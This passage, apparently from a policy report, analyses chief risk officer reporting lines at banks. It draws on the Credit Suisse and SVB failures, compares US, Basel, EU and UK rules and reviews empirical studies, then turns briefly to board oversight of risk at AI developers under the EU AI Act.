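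The investigators concluded that this was not a case where "the architecture of risk controls and processes was lacking". They blamed weak challenge, poor competence and a culture that avoided difficult conversations. But some of their findings describe design faults. The committee's rules provided for escalation to a higher level of authority only when its members disagreed. Once they had agreed on an inadequate plan, there was no formal way to take the warning further. The investment bank's CRO was also CRO of the two British subsidiaries that held the trades. Two officers in those posts might have checked each other.

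Staff departures and poor data made matters worse. Of the 94 managing directors in the risk function in 2019, 37 had left by the end of March 2021. Risk committees worked from figures that were four to six weeks old. The second-line credit team could not see the client's individual positions in its main system, so for some of its evidence it had to rely on special tests run by the business it was supposed to challenge.

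The bank's directors commissioned this account, which is a reason for caution about how it treats senior people. *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse’s Archegos mess*, a Risk.net commentary, criticised the account for not mentioning US rules that require the board or chief executive of a swap dealer to review quarterly risk reports. The group's finance chief, David Mathers, was chief executive of both subsidiaries, though the commentary acknowledged that it was not known who was responsible for the reports. The main board also had reason to ask questions, because it had ordered an investigation in 2020 after the bank lost $214 million on another hedge fund, Malachite, from which the bank had also collected too little margin.

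In its *Response to the Paul Weiss report* (2021), Credit Suisse said it had appointed a new head of the investment bank and an interim CRO. It had also begun work on a rule that would send certain breaches of risk limits to the executive board, and then to the board risk committee, if they were not fixed within five days. This rule would address the failure more directly than another reporting line, because those breaches would be reported upward even if every manager involved felt comfortable.

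### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a Californian lender to technology companies, had the reporting line that reformers wanted. Its CRO, Laura Izurieta, reported directly to the board's risk committee, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SVB Had No Chief Risk Officer for Months* (2023). The bank relied on large, mostly uninsured deposits and had put much of the money into long-term investments. It failed in March 2023 after depositors rushed to withdraw their money over two days.

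SVB had spent a year preparing for the stricter rules that apply to large banks. *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, part of the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review, concluded that the board, management and CRO failed to notice that the preparations were not working until supervisors began finding problems in late 2021. Supervisors and SVB came to think that the CRO, Izurieta, lacked the experience for a bank of that size. In February 2022, the chief executive said he intended to replace her.

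Insurance Journal (2023) reported that SVB's chief risk officer (CRO) stopped doing the job in April and left the company in October, and that Kim Olson took over in December. For about eight months, a committee of senior risk officers, many of them new, ran the risk function. Federal rules required SVB to have a CRO, but supervisors chose not to cite the bank for a violation because it was looking for a suitable candidate.

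The vacancy probably wasn't SVB's main failure, though it attracted much of the attention after the collapse. Clifford Rossi, a former risk chief of a Citigroup division, told ThinkAdvisor that his own post had been empty for eight months before he joined in 2007. SVB's problems also predated the vacancy. In a November 2019 letter to the board, the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2023) raised concerns about the independence of second-line staff who took part in risk-taking.

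Rossi was more struck by the apparent lack of risk expertise on the board committee that received the CRO's reports. In May 2022, supervisors told SVB that its board's oversight of risk was inadequate and that its internal auditors did not challenge management enough. The CRO, whom supervisors considered too inexperienced, thus reported to directors who were poorly equipped to notice the problem, and the auditors who might have alerted them were also weak.

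These are largely the judgements of supervisors who had failures of their own to explain. The Federal Reserve has since hired a consulting firm, Starling, to lead a new inquiry, noting in *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* that its own staff had done the earlier one quickly and with a limited scope. McMurray reported in *Did "inadequate talent" lead to the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank?* that one supervisor told Starling SVB had "inadequate talent or expertise" in its second line. In its initial findings in September 2026, Starling blamed a culture of risk aversion among supervisors rather than deregulation, according to Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says*. In a June letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), senators had already questioned the firm's apparent ties to Randal Quarles, the official who designed the 2019 deregulation. Starling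 plans to publish its final report in early 2027. The dispute is mainly about how much to blame supervisors and deregulation, not about whether SVB managed its risks well.

SVB also complicates the lesson of HBOS. If Moore's account is accurate, a bank should make it hard for a chief executive to remove a risk officer. At SVB, however, supervisors had concluded that the CRO wasn't up to the job, and too strong a protection would have kept her in it. Walker's condition that the board must agree to a dismissal allows for both situations, but it depends on directors being able to tell whether a CRO is doing the job badly or is just inconvenient to the chief executive.

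## What do bank rules require of the chief risk officer's position?

A binding US regulation requires the CRO of a large bank to report directly to the chief executive and the board's risk committee, but it doesn't specify who sets the CRO's pay or who can dismiss the CRO. Separate US guidelines give the board a say in both decisions, though the regulator that wrote them has proposed to exempt most of the banks they cover. EU law protects the CRO against dismissal but doesn't require a reporting line to the chief executive.

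### Which banks Regulation YY covers

The Federal Reserve's Regulation YY sets extra rules for large bank holding companies, the parent companies that own banks. Section 252.22 covers companies with at least $50 billion but less than $100 billion in assets, and section 252.33 covers those with $100 billion or more.

The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Prudential Standards (Regulation YY)* gives growing banks time to prepare. It measures a company's size by its average assets over four quarters. A company whose average passes $50 billion has about two years to comply. If its average passed that level on 31 March 2027, it would need a risk committee and a CRO by 1 April 2029. A company whose average passes $100 billion has about one year to meet the stricter rules.

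The provisions on the CRO's duties, pay and reporting lines are the same in both sections, so a $60 billion lender and a $3 trillion one must meet the same standard for the position. Under the stricter rules for larger companies, the risk committee also oversees liquidity risk, and the full board must decide at least once a year how much of that risk to accept.

### The risk committee

The risk committee approves the company's risk policies, reviews them periodically and oversees how the company manages risk worldwide. Under the Federal Reserve's rules, it must have a written charter approved by the full board, and it reports directly to the board. Risk must be its only responsibility, so a bank can't give the work to its audit committee. It must keep full records, and it must meet and review reports from the CRO at least once a quarter.

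The chair can't be anyone who has worked for the company in the past three years, or a close relative of anyone who was an executive officer during that time. The chair must also count as independent under the standards for companies listed on a stock exchange. The regulation applies these tests only to the chair, so a head of trading who retired last year could apparently still sit on the committee as an ordinary member.

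At least one member of the risk committee must have experience managing risk at a large, complex financial firm. This requirement is weak, because a committee of five could depend on one person to notice that the CRO's figures don't make sense. Silicon Valley Bank's committee apparently lacked this experience.

### The CRO's duties and pay

The CRO needs the same kind of experience. The Federal Reserve makes the CRO responsible for overseeing company-wide risk limits, the policies and systems for managing risk, and the testing of controls. The CRO must also report emerging risks and weaknesses in risk management to the committee, and resolve those weaknesses "in a timely manner".

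The duty to resolve weaknesses is hard to reconcile with the idea that the second line only checks and challenges. Suppose a CRO discovers that details of trades reach the risk department two days late. The CRO has to report this to the committee and also get it fixed. The repair may need a new computer system that the trading department must help to build and the chief executive must pay for, so the CRO has a practical reason to work closely with the chief executive. Being responsible for the repair also gives the CRO an incentive to overstate its progress to the committee.

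The company must ensure that the CRO's pay and other incentives are consistent with an objective assessment of the company's risks. A bonus tied to trading profits would be hard to defend under that standard. Under the next provision, the CRO "must report directly to both the risk committee and chief executive officer".

### What "report directly" leaves open

Regulation YY's sections on the CRO do not define the phrase. They clearly settle who receives the CRO's reports, but not the other powers that make up a reporting line. They contain nothing about private meetings with directors. They also do not expressly ban the CRO from holding a business post, although the company must have processes to keep its risk function independent.

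A bank could therefore satisfy the wording with a quarterly report and something close to a secondary reporting line from the chief risk officer to the committee. Supervisors might object, but they would have to base their objection on the general requirement of independence.

The word "directly" still rules out placing another manager between the CRO and either superior, as MF Global did with its chief operating officer.

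The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main US law passed in response to the financial crisis, now requires publicly traded bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets to have a risk committee, but its section on risk committees doesn't mention a CRO. The Federal Reserve added the CRO and the two reporting lines by regulation, so it could probably remove them without a new act of Congress.

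### The Comptroller's guidelines

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the US Treasury, supervises banks with a federal charter. Its "heightened standards" apply to those with $50 billion or more in assets. They did not apply to Silicon Valley Bank, which had a Californian charter. The standards cover the bank itself rather than its parent, but a bank that holds at least 95 per cent of its parent's assets can generally use the parent's risk arrangements if these meet the standards.

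The OCC calls the CRO a "chief risk executive" and allows a bank to have several. Its guidelines fill most of the gaps in Regulation YY:

- The chief risk executive ranks one level below the chief executive.
- The board or its risk committee approves every decision to appoint or remove the chief risk executive, as well as the officer's annual pay.
- The chief risk executive has unrestricted access to the board and its committees.
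- No executive who runs a front-line unit, such as a lending or trading department, may oversee a risk unit.

The guidelines give the chief auditor almost the same protection, with the audit committee approving appointment, removal and pay. The chief executive can't dismiss the CRO alone but can still propose that the board do so, and directors who hear only one side may agree.

Under the guidelines, risk staff should tell both the chief executive and the board or its risk committee if they disagree significantly with a front-line unit about a risk. They should also tell the board or committee if they disagree with the chief executive, or if the chief executive ignores the bank's risk rules or lets front-line units ignore them.

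Suppose a chief executive decides to keep a $2 billion portfolio of property loans that the CRO considers too risky. Under Regulation YY, the CRO might decide that this was neither a "deficiency" nor an "emerging risk" and leave it out of the quarterly report. The OCC's guidelines say the CRO should report the disagreement itself. The chief executive can still override the CRO, but the directors should learn of it in time to ask why.

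The OCC can enforce these standards even though they are called guidelines. When it adopted them, the OCC (2014) explained that it must demand a corrective plan from a bank that breaks a standard set by regulation, but can choose whether to demand one when a bank breaks a guideline. Once the OCC demands a plan, the bank has 30 days to submit it. If the bank doesn't produce an acceptable plan or carry it out, the OCC can issue a public order and enforce it in court or with fines.

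Regulation YY is binding without any such choice, but supervisors still decide how strictly to enforce it, as the CRO vacancy at Silicon Valley Bank showed. On paper, it has the most legal force of the US rules but the least detail about who has power over the CRO.

The OCC received 25 comment letters on its draft. Some banks and trade associations complained that the standards were too prescriptive or gave directors work that belonged to managers. The second complaint has some merit, since directors who spend their meetings approving procedures have less time to question the CRO.

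### The Basel principles

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision brings together bank supervisors from many countries. It can't make law, and its governance principles are guidance that national authorities apply as they see fit. The committee's *Corporate governance* (2026), a consolidated version dated 1 January, says that boards should approve the selection of the heads of control functions, including risk management, and oversee their performance. It also says the board should set the bank's risk appetite together with senior management and the CRO.

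Under the committee's 2015 principles, formal reporting lines may vary between banks, but the CRO should report to the board or its risk committee and have direct access to it. The CRO should be able to meet directors without executives present. The CRO should not run any business line or, in principle, also serve as chief financial officer or chief operating officer. The board or its risk committee should approve the CRO's appointment, dismissal and pay.

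Under the 2015 principles, a bank that removes its CRO should also announce the removal publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. Regulation YY's provisions on the CRO contain nothing similar. The public heard Paul Moore's account of his dismissal from HBOS about four years after it happened. An early announcement would have let shareholders ask about the dismissal while the bank still had time to change course, though it wouldn't have settled who was right.

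### The European Union

The EU's Capital Requirements Directive binds banks through the national laws that member states must adopt to implement it. It requires the head of the risk function, usually the CRO, to be an independent senior manager with distinct responsibility for risk. A smaller or simpler bank can give the job to another senior person who has no conflict of interest.

A bank's board, in its role of supervising management, must approve the removal of the head of risk in advance. In countries with two-tier boards, a separate supervisory board does this. The risk function must be able to report directly to the board or supervisory board, independently of senior management, and warn it about particular risks. Significant banks must have a risk committee made up entirely of non-executive directors, a stricter requirement than Regulation YY's. A bank's pay committee, if it has one,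 directly oversees the pay of senior risk officers.

The directive therefore has a rule on the power to dismiss the CRO, which Regulation YY leaves open. But it only allows the risk function to report to the board, and does not require the CRO to report regularly to two superiors. A European CRO could report day to day to the chief executive or to another executive with no conflict of interest.

The European Banking Authority also has guidelines on internal governance, which banks and national supervisors must make every effort to follow. A supervisor that doesn't intend to comply must explain why. Under the 2021 version, the head of risk should be able to challenge management's decisions, and the reasons for any objection should be recorded. A bank may also let the head of risk veto decisions made below board level, such as a large loan, but it then has to define the scope of the veto and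 how others can appeal.

The EU amended the directive in 2024 and told member states to apply most of the changes from 11 January 2026. The amended directive extends the protection against removal to the heads of compliance and internal audit. Banks must also draw up a statement of responsibilities for each senior manager. The banking authority published draft revisions of its guidelines in August 2025 to match the new text.

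### The United Kingdom

The UK adopted the directive's rules on the head of risk while it was an EU member, including the rule that the board must approve that person's removal in advance. Its regulatory guidance on the two reporting lines closely follows the Walker Review. Under this guidance, the CRO should be accountable to the board but also report to a very senior executive for operational purposes. Regulators expect that executive to be the chief executive, the finance chief or another executive director. The board or one of its committees should approve the CRO's pay.

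The UK also makes the CRO personally accountable to regulators, under its Senior Managers Regime, which began in 2016. A person needs regulators' approval to take up the "Chief Risk" post at a bank, and the bank has to submit a statement of what that person is responsible for. If the bank then breaks a rule in that area, and the CRO didn't take the steps that someone in the job could reasonably have been expected to take, regulators can fine the CRO or ban them from working in the industry.

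This changes the CRO's incentives in a way that a reporting line doesn't. A CRO who keeps quiet to please the chief executive now risks their career, and a written warning to the risk committee is good evidence that the CRO took reasonable steps. The same incentive could also lead the CRO to record every minor worry so that none can later count as an omission.

In July 2025, the government consulted on simplifying the regime, including by reducing the number of senior posts that need approval in advance.

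### The five sets of rules compared

| | US: Regulation YY | US: Comptroller's guidelines | Basel principles (2015 detail) | EU: directive and guidelines | UK: rules and guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRO reports to | Chief executive and risk committee | One level below the chief executive, with access to the board | Board or risk committee; other lines may vary | Must be able to report directly to the board in its supervisory role | Board, plus a very senior executive |
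| Appointment and dismissal | Not specified | Board or risk committee approves both | Board or risk committee approves both | Board must approve removal | Board must approve removal; regulators approve the person appointed |
| Pay | Must fit an objective assessment of risk; no decision-maker named | Board or risk committee approves | Board or risk committee approves | Pay committee or board oversees | Board or one of its committees approves |
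| Private access to directors | Not specified | Unrestricted access; private meetings not specified | Yes, without executives present | Direct access where necessary | Direct access where necessary |
| Ban on business duties | No express ban; risk function must be independent | Front-line executives can't oversee risk units | Yes | Must be independent; exception for smaller banks | Must be independent of business units |
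| Force and enforcement | Binding; Federal Reserve can take enforcement action | Guidelines; OCC may demand a plan, then issue an order or fines | Guidance; no direct enforcement | Directive binds through national law; guidelines are "comply or explain" | Rules bind and guidance informs them; regulators can punish the CRO personally |

Only Regulation YY makes both reporting lines an explicit legal duty. An AI company that copied its wording alone would have both lines but not the protections against dismissal or pay cuts that appear elsewhere in the table.

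### US changes in 2025 and 2026

As of early December 2026, US regulators had proposed or planned several changes, but the size thresholds for the CRO rules appear unchanged. Regulation YY's two reporting lines and the Comptroller's guidelines still apply from $50 billion in assets.

The most important proposal, made by the OCC (2025) in December 2025, would raise the threshold for its guidelines from $50 billion to $700 billion. *OCC Wants 'Heightened Standards' Only For Biggest Banks* (Jarvis, 2025) reports that the number of lenders covered would fall from 38 to eight, while Mondaq's *OCC Proposes Higher Threshold for Applying Heightened Standards* reports a fall from 31 organisations to five. The counts may differ because one banking group can own several banks. On either count, the guidelines would no longer cover around four-fifths of the institutions they cover now.

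The OCC argued that experience since 2014 had shown the standards to be extremely prescriptive and their burden to be justified only for the largest and most complex banks. Its examples included the provisions on when risk staff should take concerns to the chief executive and the board, such as the duty to report disagreements with the chief executive. The OCC believed that smaller banks could design arrangements that suited them better, and that other rules, among them section 252.33 of Regulation YY, would still encourage good governance.

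Regulation YY would only partly replace the OCC's guidelines. A bank freed from the guidelines would usually still belong to a holding company whose CRO reported to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. But the bank would no longer have to meet the OCC's standards on board approval of the CRO's dismissal and pay, or on the reporting of disagreements. Those standards give the CRO's reporting line to the board much of its strength.

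Size is also an imperfect guide to how dangerous a bank's failure would be. Silicon Valley Bank had roughly $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022, far below the proposed threshold, but the US authorities considered its failure threatening enough that they guaranteed all its deposits. The OCC could still apply the guidelines to a smaller bank that was highly complex or unusually risky, but it says it would do so only in extraordinary circumstances, and Silicon Valley Bank's business of taking deposits and buying long-term bonds was not especially complex.

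Comments were due by 2 March 2026. The OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026), which runs to 2 December, lists final guidelines on recovery planning but no final version of the change.

The law's stricter standards originally began at $50 billion. Congress later raised the threshold to $250 billion but let the Federal Reserve apply the standards from $100 billion (Federal Reserve, 2026). In September 2026, Reuters reported that the Fed was considering raising its own $700 billion threshold to nearly $1 trillion and moving some requirements from $100 billion to about $150 billion, according to a summary by the Chinese newspaper Securities Times, *美联储，酝酿大动作* (2026). Only Congress can change certain other thresholds.

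Those changes alone would probably have little effect on dual reporting. If the stricter part of Regulation YY began at $150 billion, a $120 billion company would presumably fall under the rules for smaller ones, which contain the same CRO provisions. The $50 billion threshold matters much more, and it may also be under review. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, told lawmakers on 1 December that the Fed was developing a proposal to update fixed-dollar thresholds across the regulations it alone controls and adjust them every five years, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

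Enforcement of these rules may weaken even where their wording stays the same. In August 2026, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted new standards for when examiners should criticise a bank. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* reports that the agencies want examiners to focus on material financial risks rather than on process and documentation. A CRO's lack of real access to the board looks like a process fault until the bank loses money, so examiners may now find it harder to object before then.

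## Did the reporting line make banks safer?

None of the main studies of bank CROs tests dual reporting. The closest compares CROs who reported to the board with CROs who reported to the chief executive. Its results favour reporting to the board, but only 13 of its banks had either arrangement. Other research links powerful risk officers and active board committees to lower risk, though cautious banks may have been more likely to have both. The study best able to deal with that problem found that requiring banks to appoint a CRO did not reduce their risk, but its data did not show whom the CRO reported to.

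### The board or the chief executive

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, recorded how US banks organised risk management in 2006 and measured how they fared in the crisis. They looked for details of the CRO's reporting line at 86 banks, generally the larger ones, and found enough information on 85. Their main outcome was the return from holding a bank's shares from the start of July 2007 to the end of 2008. The average loss across the 85 banks was 26 per cent.

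After adjusting for size, capital and other differences, banks whose CRO reported to the board did about 24 percentage points better than the remaining banks, while those whose CRO reported to the chief executive did about 28 points worse. On these estimates, a bank that would otherwise have lost 26 per cent would have lost 2 per cent if its CRO reported to the board and 54 per cent if its CRO reported to the chief executive. Return on equity, a measure of profit, showed the same pattern.

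These effects seem implausibly large for a change to the organisation chart. Only seven banks had a CRO who reported to the board and six had one who reported to the chief executive, so one or two unusual banks could account for much of the result. The published figures imply 95 per cent ranges of 7 to 41 points for the advantage of reporting to the board and almost nothing to 55 points for the disadvantage of reporting to the chief executive. The direction of the effects is more certain than their size, because Aebi and colleagues found it again when they extended the crisis period to March 2009 and when they adjusted for each bank's performance in the 1998 financial crisis.

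Many of the 72 other banks, which form the comparison group, had no CRO among their top executives. At least 20 did, but the study classed those CROs as reporting to neither the board nor the chief executive. The results therefore don't compare two reporting lines at otherwise similar banks.

Aebi and colleagues also treat the two reporting lines as alternatives, with no category for dual reporting. They recommend putting the CRO on the same level as the chief executive, ideally with both reporting to the board. Taken at face value, their results count against the line to the chief executive, which dual reporting keeps. The data can't show whether adding a line to the board would cancel the harm.

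Share returns in a crisis also measure safety only partially. A bank that turned down risky business in 2005 probably earned less that year and lost less in 2008, and the study measures only the smaller loss. Aebi and colleagues acknowledge that their preferred arrangement may somewhat reduce a bank's performance in normal times.

Their other results suggest that access to directors isn't enough. Banks with more independent boards or more directors from finance did no better in the crisis, and in some versions of the analysis did worse. One explanation Aebi and colleagues offer is that boards had pushed banks to maximise shareholders' wealth, which meant taking risks that later went wrong. A CRO reporting directly to such a board would have been heard by directors who wanted the bank to take more risk.

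Banks with a board risk committee had worse returns, unless the committee met often. In the main analysis, each extra meeting a year offset some of the disadvantage, and six or seven meetings offset all of it. Regulation YY requires four a year. The estimate of six or seven is unreliable because few of the banks had a committee, but it fits the idea that a committee's activity matters more than its existence.

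### Powerful risk officers and active committees

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied the strength of risk management more broadly. They scored 72 large listed US banking groups, which held 78 per cent of the banking system's assets in 2007, for each year from 1994 to 2009. The score combines six facts:

- whether the group had a CRO or an equivalent officer
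- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
- how the CRO's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the committee overseeing risk had worked in banking or finance
- whether that committee met more often than average

Their main outcome was tail risk, defined as the average fall in a group's share price on its worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year. When a group's score rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary, its tail risk the following year was about 13 per cent lower, or roughly 4.1 per cent instead of the typical 4.7. A simpler comparison between groups gave a reduction of about 5 per cent.

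Groups with higher scores in 2005 and 2006 also had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns during the crisis. The mere presence of a CRO can't explain this, because every group in the sample had one by 2008 under Ellul and Yerramilli's definition, which included chief credit officers and similar executives with group-wide duties.

The score does not include the CRO's reporting line. An alternative version added a seventh item, whether the main risk committee of managers reported to the board rather than to the chief executive, and the results were similar. That item covers the committee's reporting line rather than the CRO's, and adding it to the score can't show that it matters on its own.

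Ellul and Yerramilli also tried to separate the officer's effect from the committee's. In the crisis years, lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better share returns were linked mainly to a more experienced and active board committee. Higher profits were linked mainly to a CRO who was well paid relative to the chief executive. Over the longer period, when the researchers compared each bank with itself over time, the combined score had a clear link to tail risk, but neither the officer nor the committee did separately. These results mildly support having both a strong officer and an attentive committee, but they don't show how a bank should connect the two.

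### Why cautious banks confuse the comparison

A researcher could find that banks with strong CROs had smaller losses even if no CRO ever changed a decision. Suppose the owners of one bank dislike risk. They avoid speculative property loans, pay their CRO well, and ask the board to meet the CRO often. The owners of another bank want fast growth, so they make the speculative loans and give the CRO a junior post. When property prices fall, the first bank does better because it avoided those loans.

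This is an identification problem, meaning that several causes fit the data and we can't tell from the data alone which is right. It can also make CROs look harmful. A bank about to expand into complicated trading has good reason to hire a senior risk officer first. Its risk rises after the appointment, although it might have risen more without the officer.

Ellul and Yerramilli looked for signs of each explanation in what banks did after the 1998 Russian crisis. If banks strengthened risk management when they knew they needed it, those with the worst losses in 1998 should have improved most. Instead, those banks had weaker risk management than others in the following years and showed no greater improvement. That supports the explanation that a bank's general attitude to risk shapes both its lending and its CRO's position.

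The researchers used two main methods to reduce the problem. One was to compare each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of permanent differences in attitude between banks but not the effect of a change in attitude within a bank. If a new chief executive both cuts risky lending and promotes the CRO, the promotion will still appear to have caused the cut.

The other method predicted each bank's score from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk management between 1998 and 2000, which shouldn't depend on the bank's own attitude to risk. Higher predicted scores still went with lower tail risk. The method assumes that the other banks' changes were connected to the bank's later risk only through its own risk management. That is open to doubt, because banks of similar size often face the same regulators and competitors. Ellul and Yerramilli think that strong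 risk management restrains risk, but also that changes in a bank's attitude to risk affect both its risk management and its risk, and that these two effects are very difficult to separate.

### Banks that had no choice

A law that forces banks to appoint CROs helps with this problem, because the banks' own caution no longer explains the appointments. Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, used the Dodd-Frank reforms this way. Their sample covered 94 US banks between 2005 and 2015. Among banks large enough to need a CRO under the reforms, they compared those that didn't have one when the Act passed in 2010 with those that already did.

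The comparison is between changes in risk rather than levels, with risk measured by how much a bank's share price typically moved in a day. If risk fell at every bank after the crisis, the fall at banks that already had a CRO shows roughly what would have happened at the other banks without a new CRO. Any extra fall at those other banks could be the effect of the new CRO.

| | Before | After | Change |
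|---|---|---|---|
| Banks made to appoint a CRO (4) | 2.5% | 1.3% | −1.2 points |
| Banks that already had one (19) | 3.2% | 1.7% | −1.5 points |

Risk fell by 0.3 points less at the banks that had to appoint a CRO. Adjusting for other differences widened the gap to 0.4 points, which is nearly a quarter of the typical bank's risk and statistically significant. Read literally, this result means the new CROs made their banks riskier.

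That reading is probably wrong. Risk rose more during the crisis at the banks that already had CROs, so it had further to fall afterwards. When Balasubramanyan and colleagues left out 2008 and 2009, the gap disappeared. Four banks are also too few to show a moderate effect in either direction, and standard significance tests are unreliable with such a small group.

The evidence on risk committees is stronger, because 14 banks had to create one. They showed no clear reduction in risk compared with 38 banks that already had a committee. There was also no effect when banks just above the $10 billion threshold that then applied to committees were compared with banks just below it, which should be similar in most other ways. The same comparison wasn't possible for CROs, because only three banks near the $50 billion threshold were usable.

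The final version of the research extends the data to 2018. *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) reports the results of 120 versions of the analysis, covering committees and CROs. Risk was significantly lower in 3 per cent of them, about as many as chance might produce, and significantly higher in 14 per cent. The other 83 per cent showed no significant effect.

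These results concern banks that acted because they had to. A summary from LeBow College of Business, *Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2023), suggests that the banks with the most to gain from a CRO may already have hired one. Balasubramanyan and colleagues suggest that some banks may have filled the post without giving it any power. They also cite Hines and Peters, who judged that the risk committees financial firms formed voluntarily between 1994 and 2008 were largely symbolic.

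A more basic limit of the study is that Balasubramanyan and colleagues could tell from company filings whether a bank had a CRO, but not whether the CRO reported directly to the chief executive and the risk committee. They therefore put banks that already had a CRO in the comparison group, whoever the CRO reported to. Some of those banks probably had to have their CRO start reporting to the committee when the Federal Reserve's rule took effect in 2015, since the FSB had found few firms that required it. If that change made them safer, the comparison would not have shown the benefit, or would even have made the banks appointing CROs for the first time look worse.

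### Risk officers who encouraged risk

A CRO may also have goals other than reducing risk. In *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), the sociologists Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin examined why banks' holdings of new and untested derivatives rose sharply after many banks appointed CROs. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a share price. The study covered 1995 to 2010 and, according to Ncontracts' *3 Reasons Chief Risk Officers Fail* (2017), the 157 largest US banks.

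Pernell, Jung and Dobbin think CROs encouraged the growth in two ways. First, many took the job intending to maximise risk-adjusted returns, meaning the profit a bank earns for each unit of risk. Suppose a trading desk is allowed to risk losing $100 million but normally risks $60 million. A CRO who wants to minimise losses would be happy to leave the other $40 million unused, but one who wants the best return from the permitted risk may recommend a derivative that uses it. In an American Sociological Association press release, Pernell says CROs saw derivatives as tools for taking risk up to the allowed limit.

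Appointing a senior risk officer could also make a bank's other managers less careful, since they might feel that somebody else was dealing with risk. Pernell and her coauthors call this moral licensing. She told the University of Toronto that the appointments may have reduced managers' incentive to police their own departments.

The identification problem applies here too, since a bank planning to buy more derivatives might well hire a CRO to manage them. Derivatives can also reduce risk, as when a bank uses them to protect itself against rising interest rates. The other studies don't clearly confirm the link. Ellul and Yerramilli found no significant connection between their score before the crisis and derivatives trading during it. Balasubramanyan and colleagues found no significant change in derivatives trading at banks that had to appoint a CRO.

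Still, both mechanisms are plausible, and a line to the board wouldn't necessarily stop either. Directors who want higher profits may welcome a CRO who finds unused capacity for risk. Other managers may relax even more if they know the CRO speaks directly to the board.

### Similar posts with different influence

The statistical studies measure whether a bank had a CRO, or how senior the CRO was. Field research inside banks' risk departments has found differences in the role that these measures don't capture. Some CROs tried to become strategic advisers, with an expert voice in the bank's most important decisions. Others acted more as strategic controllers, who built risk measures into the bank's system for judging performance.

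Risk departments also differed in how far they trusted numbers. Enthusiasts concentrated on measuring risk, while sceptics gave senior managers alternative scenarios and expert opinions about emerging dangers.

Two CROs who both report directly to their bank's risk committee can prompt quite different discussions, depending on how they describe a risk. If the bank is considering a large expansion in property lending, one CRO might tell the committee that the plan would use 8 per cent of the bank's risk limit. This makes it easier to compare the plan with other uses of money and to enforce a limit. Another might describe what would happen if property prices fell by a third and the bank's main funders withdrew at the same time. This approach is better suited to a danger that the bank's models leave out, but directors may find it easier to dismiss as opinion.

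Risk experts also help decide what their job covers, sometimes trying to take on new areas and sometimes avoiding responsibility for them. This affects which risks they report. Michael Stockman's job at MF Global did not formally include liquidity, so directors might not have heard about this vital subject even through a perfect reporting line.

The amount of contact between CROs and risk committees also varies. Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) described two regional US banks before the Federal Reserve's rule was final. At Fifth Third, the CRO sent the risk committee a monthly set of risk measures and spoke to its chair about every other week. At KeyCorp, the CRO met with the committee every other month. A study that recorded only the formal reporting line could group both banks with one whose CRO sent a quarterly report and never spoke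 to the chair.

A formal reporting structure also can't make directors knowledgeable. JPMorgan had both a CRO and a board risk committee when it lost $6 billion on trades in 2012, and Bank Director noted that one of the committee's three members ran a natural history museum. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, said senior managers had been misinformed and had passed the misinformation on to the committee. A CRO with a direct line to the committee could have helped only by having better information than those managers.

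### What this implies for the reporting line

| Study | What differed between banks | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aebi and colleagues | CRO reported to the board, to the chief executive or to neither | Smaller crisis losses with the board, larger with the chief executive | Only 13 banks had either line; cautious banks may have chosen the board |
| Ellul and Yerramilli | Strength of the CRO's position and of the board committee | Lower tail risk with a higher score | Score leaves out the CRO's reporting line; attitudes to risk may explain both |
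| Balasubramanyan and colleagues | Whether the law forced the bank to add a CRO or risk committee | No reliable effect on risk | Only four banks had to add a CRO; reporting lines not observed |
| Pernell, Jung and Dobbin | Whether the bank had appointed a CRO | More use of new derivatives | Banks planning to use derivatives may have hired CROs |

The case for simply requiring a CRO is weak. The best-designed study found no benefit, and some large banks fared much better than others in the crisis even though nearly all had one. There is better evidence for giving the CRO high standing and having an experienced board committee that meets often. Some of that evidence probably reflects the kind of bank that chooses such arrangements, but the link between these arrangements and safer banks remained after several attempts to remove this effect.

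Almost all the evidence on the reporting line itself comes from Aebi and colleagues. It suggests that a CRO who reports only to the chief executive is in a worse position than one who reports to the board, which is consistent with the arguments about filtering and conflicts of interest. There is too little of it to estimate how much difference the line makes. It also can't show whether a CRO who reports to both would do as well as one who reports only to the board, or would in practice behave like one who reports only to the chief executive. Banks adopted dual reporting because of their experience in the crisis and the logic of the arrangement, without proof that it worked.

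## What do AI rules and company law ask for?

US law requires a large bank's CRO to report to both the chief executive and a board committee, but the EU, California and New York have no such requirement for AI companies. The closest is a voluntary EU code, which calls for a board committee to oversee the risks from a company's models and an executive, such as a CRO, to monitor them, but doesn't call for the executive to report to the committee. Company law gives directors a separate reason to want such reports. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, shareholders can sue directors who make no effort to learn about the company's central risks, though these suits usually fail.

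### The four responsibilities in the EU code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four duties: evaluating the models, assessing and mitigating the risks, reporting serious incidents, and keeping the models secure. None of the four mentions a company's board or officers.

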